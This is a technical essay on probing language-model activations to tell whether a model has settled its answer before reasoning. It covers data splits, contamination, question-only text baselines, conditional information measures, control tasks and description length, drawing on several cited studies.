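The researcher must also keep related questions together in the inner folds and fit any preprocessing, such as rescaling the activations, on the training folds alone. Since each outer fold may lead to a different layer, the average describes the procedure of choosing and training a probe, not any one layer.

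Di Cicco used a version of this method to predict, from the last prompt token, whether Qwen3-4B would write code that passed its tests. Over 50 random outer splits, the inner cross-validation chose among layers 29 to 36, picking layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. This variation is unsurprising because the layers' average scores differed by only 0.005. The AUROC was 0.881. Di Cicco reports an interval of ±0.008, but all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, so the interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about how the probe would do on a new set of tasks. A standard approximation for AUROC puts that uncertainty at about ±0.03.

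With plenty of data, a simpler method is enough. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers chose one of 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, keeping each pair in the same fold, and then scored the probe on separate evaluation sets. Fixing the layer and position before looking at any scores also works.

### Writing questions in which the words do not predict the answer

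A grouped split cannot remove a clue that all the questions share. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's early version, the missing category names would have given a probe a clue under any split, so the researchers had to change the questions.

Their correction made true and false questions more alike. Every question now asks about a category from the statements. Some false questions reverse a stated relationship (all snicks are cumps, but a cump need not be a snick), and others use an unrelated category from the list. The researchers also shuffled the order of the statements. In puzzles about named objects, a researcher can also add copies with the names swapped, so that each name is the right answer equally often and appears equally often in each position. A preference for a name or position then no longer helps the probe.

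Minimal pairs change the answer while keeping the words. Take two short arguments:

- The lamp is old. If the lamp is heavy, then it is old. Therefore, the lamp is heavy.
- The lamp is heavy. If the lamp is heavy, then it is old. Therefore, the lamp is old.

The first is invalid, because the lamp could be old without being heavy, and the second is valid. Both contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words gives them the same score, and its AUROC over a set of such pairs is exactly 0.5. Because the probe's label is the model's final answer, this guarantee covers only the pairs in which the model gives two different answers, and a paper should report the number of such pairs. Both members of a pair should also go on the same side of the split, as Yen's result shows.

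Word order can still reveal whether these arguments are valid. In the pair above, the conclusion ends with the same word as the rule only when the argument is valid. Testing on new phrasings guards against reliance on such cues. Kean and Boix-Adsera wrote their logic questions in 14 families of templates and held out three entirely, including one that expresses the rule as a relation between sets. They also balanced negation, with 2,680 questions for each combination of valid or invalid argument and affirmative or negated rule. Another test set used made-up words, so that real-world plausibility could not help.

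A second dataset in a different format is an even stricter test, but a probe can fail it even when the activations contain the information. In *Why2Speak*, a probe trained on three-line excerpts performed near chance on full conversations. New probes trained on the full conversations showed broadly the same pattern as before, so the activations still encoded the information, but in a different way.

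A probe can also transfer well by luck. Yen trained one on the paired dataset and applied it to a different task, where it separated two kinds of claim with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. But the middle 95% of random directions in the same activations scored from 0.09 to 0.91. After Yen corrected for the number of layers tested, only the last layer beat the random directions, and that result depended on how Yen drew them. A transferred probe therefore needs a comparison with random directions as well as with 0.5.

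### Questions the model has already seen

Unlike the leaks described so far, which affect the probe, benchmark contamination affects the model itself, because its training data included the test material. Braun (2026) lists several forms in *Excess Separability*: the training text may contain the question word for word, a paraphrase of it, the document the question is based on, or a later discussion of the benchmark.

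When a question is contaminated, the model may retrieve a stored answer as soon as it has read the prompt, and its reasoning may then contribute nothing. A probe could correctly detect this recall, but the result would reveal little about new questions, for which the model has no stored answer. Splitting the questions differently doesn't help, because the model may have seen questions in both the probe's training set and its test set. Contamination doesn't prove that the model recalled the answer, however. Braun cites earlier work showing that a model can memorise an item without using the memory when it answers.

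One way to test for recall is to compare the benchmark with new questions of the same kind. GSM1k is a set of newly written maths problems that match GSM8K in how often people solve them, how many steps they take and how large the answers are. If an early answer were much easier to decode on the old set than on a matched new one, recall would be a likely explanation. Matching is important because questions from before and after a model's training cutoff differ in topic and style, so simply comparing them can mislead. Braun cites a study in which classifiers without access to the model could tell old texts from new ones.

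Researchers cannot yet rely on a probe to detect contamination. Braun's method detected none even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, so a negative result doesn't show that a benchmark is uncontaminated. Generating fresh puzzles with invented names and random structure is safer. The format may have appeared in the training data, but the model is very unlikely to have stored the answer to a particular puzzle.

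## Measuring how much the question's wording already gives away

Careful question writing and data splitting remove the clues a researcher has thought of, but others may remain. To measure how much these give away, she can train a classifier to predict the model's final answer from the question text alone, which is called a question-only baseline. Comparing this baseline with the probe is not straightforward, because the text always contains at least as much information about the answer as the activations do.

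### Why the state cannot contain more than the question

Write q for everything in the prompt that varies from question to question, including the order of the options. If the worked examples also vary, they belong to q as well. The rest of the prompt and the model's weights are fixed, so the model computes its pre-reasoning state h from q alone, and each q has exactly one h (apart from tiny rounding differences between runs). Let A be the final answer. The mutual information I(A;q) is the number of bits by which knowing q reduces our uncertainty about A. For a yes/no answer that splits evenly, it lies between 0 and 1. Then

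$$I(A;h)\le I(A;q).$$

The proof takes one line. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in q and h together in two ways:

$$I(A;q,h)=I(A;q)+I(A;h\mid q)=I(A;h)+I(A;q\mid h)$$

Given q, h adds no information about A, so I(A;h | q) is zero. Since I(A;q | h) cannot be negative, I(A;h) cannot exceed I(A;q). This holds for both sampled and greedy answers, so no probe can find information about the answer that the question lacks.

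Even when the question's wording determines the answer, a model's activations can make the answer easier to extract. The digits settle both "Is 7,919 prime?" and "Is 7,921 prime?", but a classifier that uses only the last digit cannot determine that 7,919 is prime and 7,921 is 89 × 89. If the model's layers had computed this, a simple probe might extract the answer from the activations, although no equally simple classifier could extract it from the digits. A probe's score therefore measures how accessible the answer is, and we can interpret it only by comparing it with how well simple classifiers do on the text alone.

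### Four baselines, from weak to strong

Which text classifier a researcher picks decides what the comparison can show.

| Baseline | What it can use | What a probe shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | Number of tokens, option order, template, number of clues | The probe does not rely on these features alone |
| Bag of words or TF-IDF | Which words occur and how often | The state offers more than the sum of single-word clues |
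| Frozen sentence embedding | Topic and general meaning | The state offers more than a ready-made summary of the text |
| Another model's activations | Whatever a comparable model extracts from the question | The state contains something specific to the probed model |

A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a question and ignores their order. A common refinement, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that occur in many questions. Researchers usually feed these counts to a logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each word. It can learn that "iPhone" often goes with "yes", but it cannot detect that two words are unlikely together. Cox and colleagues mention the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw", which is implausible because Messi plays football. Neither "Messi" nor "free throw" is suspicious on its own, so the classifier should do badly on such sentences. A linear probe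 also only adds up its inputs, so if it succeeds on them, the model's layers have probably already combined the name with the action. That success would not show whether the layers have produced an answer or only a general signal that something is odd.

A sentence embedding is a single vector that a separate model, usually one trained for search, computes from the whole text. It captures some combinations of words. "Frozen" means the researcher leaves this model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its vectors.

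For the last baseline, she trains the same kind of probe on another language model's activations but keeps the first model's final answers as labels. If this new probe scores as well as the original, the original may be relying on facts that any comparable model would extract from the question. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a reason to expect similar scores. They prove that if two models always produce the same outputs, under certain conditions their final-layer states differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Every linear probe on one model then has an exact counterpart on the other. They also transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labels for Mistral.

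Equal scores don't rule out an early decision, because both models may have reached the same answer early. Questions on which the models' final answers differ are the most useful. If the first model's activations predict its answers to these questions and the second model's activations don't, the predictions are unlikely to rely on facts that both models extract.

All these baselines need the same training questions, splits and label as the probe. A text classifier trained on gold answers instead of the model's final answers would look weaker than it is, because its training labels would not include the model's characteristic mistakes.

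### When the text model solves the question

A text model that is strong enough will solve the questions, and then it no longer measures surface features. This is a problem if a researcher keeps trying stronger text models until one matches the probe. In the extreme case, the baseline is a copy of the probed model that writes out its reasoning and answers. Under greedy decoding, the copy always gives the same final answer as the probed model, so no probe could predict that answer better, even if the answer was fixed before the probed model wrote a word.

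A cue in a question's wording can also be a valid way to solve it. In the Logical Deduction example that Cox and colleagues print, a blue book is to the right of an orange one, the orange one is to the right of a black one, and the question is whether the black book is the leftmost. The black book is the only one that no clue places to the right of another. A text classifier could learn to check for that, and in puzzles of this form the check correctly identifies the leftmost book. If a probe did no better than such a classifier, the model might still have worked out the answer, perhaps in the same way.

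Removing the information needed to solve a question can show whether the text model relies on that information or on surface features. In the book puzzle, the researcher can remove the clues and give the text model only the statement to be judged. If the model still predicts the answers well, it must be using surface features. If its score drops to chance, it was using the clues, though perhaps only in a shallow way. High accuracy on the gold answers doesn't distinguish these cases, because a leak in the dataset also produces it.

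A bigger text model is not always a stronger baseline. Kirin compared a probe on the activations with several classifiers that were given only the text. It used a different label, whether the model's answer would be correct, and a later position, 48 tokens into the reasoning. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a TF-IDF classifier, 0.770 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, and only 0.552 for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some answers stated more than one conclusion, and when Kirin used the first instead of the last for the label, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 while the probe's rose to 0.777. Such swings are not very surprising, since the main test had only 45 incorrect answers. A researcher who tried only Qwen would have concluded that the activations predicted correctness much better than the text did, so researchers should report several text classifiers and several training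 runs of each.

### Speaking or staying silent

The clearest published use of a text baseline before reasoning is in *Why2Speak*. Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and must decide whether to speak now or stay silent. The model has a built-in switch that lets it either reason first or answer at once. The researchers trained logistic regressions on its activations at the end of the prompt and after the reasoning, and a TF-IDF classifier on the text of the conversation. They chose the layer by nested cross-validation and compared cases within one kind of scenario. The AUROCs were:

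| Model | Text alone | Probe before reasoning | Probe after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, reasoning first | 0.631 ± 0.053 | 0.664 ± 0.034 | 0.976 ± 0.045 |
| Direct classifier, no reasoning | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

When the model reasons first, a probe applied before the reasoning scores 0.033 higher than the text classifier, a difference smaller than the reported spread of either score. The researchers conclude that there is little sign of a decision at that point beyond what the text predicts. The probe's high score after the reasoning is harder to interpret, because the model has already written its explanation and the probe may partly be detecting what it says.

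The direct classifier is Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to output its decision as the next token. Its score of 0.997 serves as a positive control, showing that a probe at this position can find a decision when there is one, even when the text baseline is weak. The comparison changes two things at once, because the direct classifier has different weights and skips the reasoning. The unmodified model would have been a poor substitute, because without reasoning it chose to speak in 98.9% of the cases that called for silence.

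Before the model reasons, its activations contain a good deal of information about the situation but little about what the model will do. Each scenario contains one of five kinds of gap in the group's knowledge, such as a factual error or a missing definition. Before the reasoning, a probe identified the right kind with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, balanced accuracy had dropped to 0.335.

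One reason for caution is the small sample. The part of the study that follows the decision through the reasoning had only 196 cases, and the researchers held out 30% of them for testing. With 59 test cases split about evenly between the two classes, the AUROC of an uninformative classifier has a standard error of about 0.076. Averaging over repeated splits makes the estimate more stable but adds no new cases. If the comparison before the reasoning used a similar number of cases, it could easily have missed a real gain of a few hundredths.

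The figures in the table come from reconstructed three-line excerpts. On full conversations, the researchers found a modest signal beyond the text baseline, so they describe the result as specific to the short excerpts. The difference may arise because long conversations contain many words unrelated to the decision, which makes a baseline built on word counts less accurate. If so, a sentence embedding might close part of the gap.

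### Adding the activations to the text

Comparing a probe's score with a text classifier's score doesn't show whether the activations add information beyond the text. If both reach an AUROC of 0.80, they may be using the same information or quite different information. A probe can also score below the text classifier and still use information the text features lack. A better test is to train one classifier on the text features and another on the text features and activations together, then measure how much better the second one predicts.

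Two papers provide the theory. In 2020, Xu et al. defined usable information, which depends on the kind of classifier that is allowed to read the data. Let $\mathcal V$ be the permitted set of classifiers, for instance all logistic regressions. The uncertainty that remains after reading X is the lowest average log loss that any of them can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f(A\mid X)\right]$$

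Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information can grow when a model processes its input, as in the example of the prime numbers. In 2021, Hewitt et al. extended this to conditional probing, which measures what a representation adds to a baseline b:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to A\mid b)=H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid b)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid b,h)$$

Here b would be the text features and h the activations. The result depends on both choices. A positive value with TF-IDF as b means only that logistic regression gets something from the activations that it could not get from word counts.

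#### A worked example

Suppose that a model answers half of the questions with "yes". A text classifier guesses the model's answer correctly on 80% of questions, and so does a probe, with the same accuracy for "yes" and "no". In one scenario, the probe makes the same guess as the text classifier every time. In the other, its mistakes are unrelated to the text classifier's. The AUROCs are:

| Scenario | Text alone | Probe alone | Text and probe together |
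|---|---|---|---|
| Same guesses | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated mistakes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If the probe and the text classifier make unrelated mistakes, they agree on 68% of questions and are right on 94% of those. On the other 32%, the combined classifier does no better than chance. The text alone leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per question and the combination leaves 0.54, so the activations add 0.18 bits. If the probe only repeats the text classifier's guesses, the activations add no information.

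This gain would not show up in accuracy. On the questions where the two disagree, the combined classifier is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 64% plus 16%, which is still 80%. Its scores are a better guide to which guesses to trust, and only a metric that uses those scores, such as AUROC or log loss, will reflect the improvement.

With 500 test questions, half with the answer "yes", the gain of 0.096 in AUROC has a standard error of about 0.013 and a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.12. With 100 questions, the interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.15. These figures assume that both classifiers are tested on the same questions. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.022 for the larger test set.

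#### How to run the test

1. Train the text classifier and choose its settings on the training questions only.
2. Train the combined classifier on the same questions, choosing its settings separately.
3. Score both on the same held-out questions and subtract one AUROC from the other.
4. Draw a new test set of the same size from the held-out questions, with replacement and keeping related questions together, and compute the difference again. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

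The second step can go wrong without anyone noticing. Kirin at first compressed the activations and the text features together with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Because there were 24,576 activation values and only a handful of text features, the text features got 0.011% of the weight in one dataset. The "combined" classifier was in effect a probe on the activations alone, and the reported gain was only the difference between two separate scores. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the activations and then adding the text features.

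TF-IDF has the opposite problem, because it can produce thousands of features. A convenient solution is to reduce the text classifier's output to a single score and append that score to the activations. The training scores must come from cross-validation, so that the text classifier never scores a question it was trained on. Otherwise its scores would look nearly perfect in training, and the combined classifier would rely on them too much.

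In Kirin's corrected analysis of 1,164 new questions, a baseline predicted whether the answer would be correct from features such as prompt length and proof depth, together with the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, and the activations alone had 0.683. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.734, an improvement that comparing the separate scores would not reveal. But the 95% interval for the gain of 0.053 over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the activations may have added little or nothing. The result also depended on how questions with tied values were assigned to cross-validation folds, which the code had not fixed. Over 31 random orders of the ties, the gain varied between 0.052 and 0.064, and its interval excluded zero in 16 of them. Repeating the whole procedure with several splits captures this variation, which the bootstrap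 in step 4 misses because it leaves the trained classifiers unchanged.

#### When the text leaves no room

The combined test cannot show much when the text alone predicts the answer almost perfectly. If TF-IDF has an AUROC of 0.98, adding the activations can raise it by at most 0.02, even if every answer is fixed before the model reasons. A researcher can instead pair each "yes" question with a "no" question that has nearly the same text score, and count how often the probe ranks the "yes" question higher. If the probe only captures the same information as the text classifier, it should rank the "yes" question higher in about half of the pairs.

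Testing a probe only on the questions that the text classifier got wrong would be a mistake, because any probe that uses the same cues is bound to score below chance on them, even if it also has useful information of its own.

### Studies that predict correctness or refusal

In most studies that compare a probe with a text baseline, the probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly or whether it will refuse, rather than which answer it will give. These results show how much the choice of baseline matters, but they don't show whether the model already has an answer before it reasons, because a probe can predict failure by detecting that a question is hard.

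Di Cicco, who predicted whether Qwen3-4B's code would pass its tests, used the weakest kind of baseline, prompt length alone. It had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. Di Cicco also removed the effect of length from the activations. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the state, he fitted a straight line on the training tasks to predict the number from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. The probe then scored 0.842. Random forests, gradient boosting and a small neural network did no better with length than logistic regression, so the length baseline's low score isn't due to using too simple a classifier.

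The result rules out a linear dependence on length, but little else. Subtracting a straight-line fit does not remove a curved relationship with length, and it leaves most information about topic and difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a TF-IDF classifier might have identified the hard ones from their vocabulary. If harder tasks have longer descriptions, the subtraction also removes part of a real signal about difficulty.

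In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared the probe with the best of four baselines. The first was TF-IDF, the second used numerical features of the question, the third added the question's subject area, and the fourth also added a label for its expected difficulty. The 784 questions included well-known facts, obscure ones, and events after the model's training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong.

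For correctness, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline across all questions, and 3.0 points more accurate on questions about events before the cutoff. On the obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate. These differences were all within the variation between cross-validation folds. The comparison also slightly favoured the probe, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers but only the best of four baselines.

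The probe did better at predicting refusals. Among questions that the model either refused or got wrong, it was 7.4 points more accurate than TF-IDF. All the refusals concerned events after the cutoff, so a classifier could have exploited the dates. But among only the questions about events after the cutoff, the probe's lead grew to 9.6 points. Both leads were about four times the standard deviation between folds.

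Kazei argues that the model's late layers must represent a refusal because refusing is something the model itself does, whereas whether an answer is correct also depends on facts the model need not represent. On this view, the late layers should also represent a final answer once the model has settled on it. But Kazei had switched off the model's reasoning, so the probe read the state from which the model produced the first word of its reply. Nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction into words, the ten strongest were all forms of "as", so the probe had largely found the next word. When a model does reason, the next word begins its reasoning text, so a gain for refusals is weak evidence that the state before reasoning already contains the final answer.

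The gain for correctness isn't small for every model. On two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B's activations beat the best text baseline by 21 to 25 points. Qwen3-1.7B's lead on PopQA was only 4.4 points. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained 5.8, so size does not seem to explain the difference. Kazei suspects the cause is how each company trained its models.

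In Kirin's data, the model's state at the last prompt token, before the reasoning, added little to the question features and confidence scores. Including it raised the AUROC for predicting correctness from 0.681 to 0.709.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses a question-only baseline that the researchers call an assessor, a classifier trained on embeddings of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The phrase "question-only linear probes" in the paper's subtitle can mislead readers, because those probes read the model's activations after the question and before the answer, and so are not question-only baselines.

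Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe and an assessor on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On new trivia questions, the assessor did slightly better than the probe. On other topics, the probe usually did better. Its AUROC was 5 to 18 points higher on questions about which country a city is in, and 10 to 22 points higher on questions about famous people's birth years. No method predicted success on GSM8K maths problems well.

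The researchers conclude that the assessor relied on patterns peculiar to the trivia set, while the probe found a signal that carries over to other topics. That is plausible, but the two comparisons test different things. The comparison on new trivia questions tests whether the probe's score on trivia needs anything beyond the questions' wording, and there the embedding did at least as well as the probe. The probe's lead on other topics shows that its direction generalises better. A researcher making a claim about a model's final answers should report both comparisons.

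### What Cox and colleagues' results need

The main text of Cox and colleagues' ICML 2026 workshop paper reports no question-only baseline. The alternative explanations it discusses at length concern the steering experiments, not the wording of the questions. For now, the near-perfect scores on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry could come from a decision the model has already made, from single words in the questions, or from something in between.

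The published examples suggest where to look, although a handful of examples cannot show how common a cue is:

- **Anachronisms.** "iPhone" appears in a sentence about the Second World War. If sentences without an anachronism rarely mention modern devices, the word alone gives the answer away. If the dataset also has people using iPhones in the present day, it helps much less.
- **Social Chemistry.** Actions such as "Keeping things clean" and "telling on people" contain words with a clear moral flavour. TF-IDF may do well here, although 500 short training examples may not contain enough of the relevant words. An embedding would then be the fairer test.
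- **Sports Understanding.** What matters is whether the player and the action belong to the same sport, so word counts should do poorly and embeddings somewhat better.
- **Logical Deduction.** The puzzles probably share most of their vocabulary, which would leave word counts close to chance. An easy cue would be a statement that repeats one of the clues word for word. The published example does not do this, but a short script could count the repeats in the full dataset.

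If these guesses are right, the tasks with the highest raw scores may not offer the best evidence. Suppose TF-IDF scored 0.97 on Anachronisms and 0.55 on Logical Deduction for Gemma 2 9B. The probe scores 0.999 and 0.878 on these tasks, so it would lead by 0.03 on Anachronisms and 0.33 on Logical Deduction. Logical Deduction would then give clearer evidence that the layers add information beyond the question's wording, even though the probe scores lower on it.

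The test would take little computing. Each of the 20 combinations of model and task needs its own text classifier, because the models give different final answers to the same questions. The existing 500 training and 500 test questions would work, provided that related questions stay on the same side of the split. Each classifier's input should include the answer options in the order they appeared in the model's prompt.

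Cox and colleagues have already run five models on the same four tasks, so the comparison with another model's activations would take little extra work. They could train a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B's activations to predict Gemma 2 9B's final answers and score it on the questions where the two models disagree. There may be too few of those questions for a firm result. On both Anachronisms and Logical Deduction, each model gets between 10% and 13% of the questions wrong after reasoning. Two models disagree on a yes/no question only when exactly one of them is wrong, so these two can disagree on at most about a quarter of the test questions, and on fewer if they share some mistakes.

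## Choosing a probe that does not solve the task itself

An expressive probe can compute an answer from information in the activations even if the model has not done so, while a weak or badly trained probe can miss an answer the model has already computed.

### From difference of means to attention pooling

The table compares four common designs for a yes/no answer and a state of 2,560 numbers, the size of one cell in Gemma-3-4B-it's grid.

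| Probe | How it scores a question | Numbers it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Compares the state with the direction from the average "no" state to the average "yes" state | 2,560 |
| Logistic regression | Takes a weighted sum of the state's numbers, with weights chosen to predict the training labels | 2,561 |
| Multilayer perceptron with 512 hidden units | Takes 512 weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the results in another weighted sum | about 1.3 million |
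| Attention pooling | Takes a weighted average over many tokens and learns which tokens should count most | about 5,100 |

Cox and colleagues used difference of means. Logistic regression can do better because it corrects for variation unrelated to the answer. Suppose one number in the state is the answer (+1 for "yes", −1 for "no") plus a random quantity z that depends on the topic, and a second number is z alone. The average "yes" and "no" states differ only in the first number, so difference of means ignores the second. If z follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, difference of means has an AUROC of 0.68. Logistic regression learns to subtract z and has an AUROC of 1. Cox and colleagues' lower scores, such as those on Logical Deduction, may understate what a linear probe could find.

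Neither of these linear probes can detect whether two features match. Suppose the state contains one number for the player's sport and one for the sport of the action, each +1 for football and −1 for basketball. The sentence is plausible if the numbers are equal. Every weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of 0.5, but a multilayer perceptron with only two hidden units can classify every sentence correctly. Its success would show that the state contains both sports, but not that the model has compared them.

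Linear probes can still solve tasks that only require adding up evidence. If an action is usually acceptable when its description has more positive than negative words, a linear probe can add up that evidence itself.

### Why only held-out scores count

With more dimensions than training questions, a linear probe can fit any labels at all. Write the 500 training states as the rows of a matrix $X$ with 2,560 columns, and the labels as a vector $\mathbf y$ of +1s and −1s. Unless one of the states is an exact weighted sum of others, the weights

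$$\mathbf w=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\mathbf y$$

give $X\mathbf w=\mathbf y$, which means that the probe gets every training question right. This works for all $2^{500}$ possible labellings, including ones produced by tossing a coin.

Even difference of means would fit about 99% of coin-toss labels if the 2,560 numbers varied independently, because each question shifts the average for its own label towards itself. Real activations are strongly correlated, so the true figure would be lower. Both probes would drop to 50% on new questions. The five models that Cox and colleagues tested have between 1,536 and 3,584 numbers per state, so perfect training scores would have been uninformative there too.

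Testing a probe on held-out questions shows whether it has memorised individual questions, but not whether it has learned to solve the task itself. A probe that has learned the task, like the multilayer perceptron in the sports example, also works on new questions.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn without the model's help. They studied part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on) using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For their control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy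 on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. The control task therefore shows that the network could have memorised each word's usual tag, though not that it did. This makes its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

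Shrinking the hidden layer made the network more selective, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or a smaller training set could also help. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but neither it nor stopping the training early reliably helped. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

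Selectivity can also reverse a ranking of layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may score higher on the first layer only because the word's identity is easier to read there. The same problem affects claims about the layer at which a model's answer is determined.

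### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should simply use the best probe they can train. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, and any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

$$I(A;h)\ge H(A)-H_q(A\mid h)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, and $H_q(A\mid h)$ is the probe's expected log loss. The better the probe predicts, the closer the bound comes to the true value. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the probe "learned the task", because it could only do so if the activations contained the necessary information. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since memory is part of knowing a language.

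One study replaces the control task with a control function, which reduces the activations to something simpler, such as the identity of the word without its context. It then measures how much more a probe learns from the full activations than from the simplified version. For the language model BERT, the full activations beat a standard set of word vectors at part-of-speech tagging in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative, although the true gain cannot be. The researchers attribute this to limited training data. So even a carefully tuned probe measures how easy the information is to extract, as well as how much there is.

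*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) defends Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. It also shows that control tasks and control functions have the same errors, apart from terms that don't matter for the choice of probe. In the paper's experiments, the two methods largely agreed on which probes to prefer.

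Mutual information is the wrong target for research on early answers, because a powerful enough probe could extract the answer by solving the question itself. Pimentel and colleagues similarly argue that perfect linguistic probes would reveal facts about language rather than about the model, and they recommend studying how easily information can be extracted. Their argument is more useful when a simple probe fails, because the probe's score is only a lower bound on the information in the state.

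### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to extract a label. Imagine that Alice knows the states and the labels, Bob knows only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks that end at questions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the total length is

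$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ questions. An invented example with 500 yes/no questions shows how this differs from accuracy:

| Questions sent | Bits per answer, easy signal | Bits per answer, hard signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 26–50 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 51–100 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
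| 101–250 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 251–500 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total bits** | **140** | **270** |

After 250 questions, the probes predict equally well, so comparing their final accuracy might show no difference. But the hard signal takes nearly twice as many bits, because its probe needed many more examples to learn it.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a network that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, which ELMo computes before processing any context, the network was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Description length put them in the right order, since the real tags had a shorter description (173 kilobits) than the random ones (302 kilobits). Across ten probe settings, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight and description length in none.

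A short description length doesn't prove that the model has computed the answer. If the word "iPhone" predicts the answer, a probe can learn that from very few questions. The probe's description length should therefore be compared with the text classifier's.

### Control scores also depend on the model

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested an assumption behind control tasks, that a probe's accuracy on random tags measures only its ability to memorise. If so, its accuracy should be the same whichever model supplies the activations. They trained probes on OpenAI's GPT-2 and on a copy with its weights reset to random values. On the random tags, a multilayer perceptron's accuracy fell from 69.6% with the trained model to 45.7% with the reset one, and logistic regression's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%.

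Training probably makes words easier to tell apart in the activations, which also makes their random tags easier to memorise. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, so a researcher has to measure it again for each model and layer instead of taking a probe's selectivity from another paper.

### A control task when each question has one label

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because the same words recur in training and testing. In most pre-reasoning experiments, each question occurs only once. If every question gets its own random label, memorising the training labels won't help the probe with new questions, so even the most expressive probe scores at chance. Selectivity is then the score on the real task minus chance, which doesn't measure how expressive the probe is.

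The random labels must instead follow a feature that recurs:

1. Choose a feature that many questions share, such as the player in Sports Understanding or the colour of the book that a puzzle asks about.
2. Assign "yes" or "no" at random to each value of that feature, with roughly the same proportion of "yes" labels as in the real task. Use the same assignment in training and testing.
3. Train the probe with the same settings and number of questions as for the real task, and score it on held-out questions.
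4. Repeat this with several random assignments and average the scores. With only 20 players, a single assignment could happen to resemble a real distinction, such as the one between footballers and basketball players.

The control feature has to appear in both the training and test sets. This can conflict with a grouped split, which keeps related questions in the same set. The researcher can choose a feature that appears in several groups. If she splits by story, for example, she can use character names that occur in many stories.

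Assigning random labels to the values of a single feature tests only whether the probe can memorise. To test whether it can also combine features, the researcher can assign a random label to each pair of values from two features. In a book puzzle with eight colours, the pair could be the first colour mentioned and the colour in the statement to be judged. That gives 64 pairs, with about eight examples of each in 500 training questions. There is no reason to expect the model to compute these labels, so a high score would suggest that the probe can combine the colours itself.

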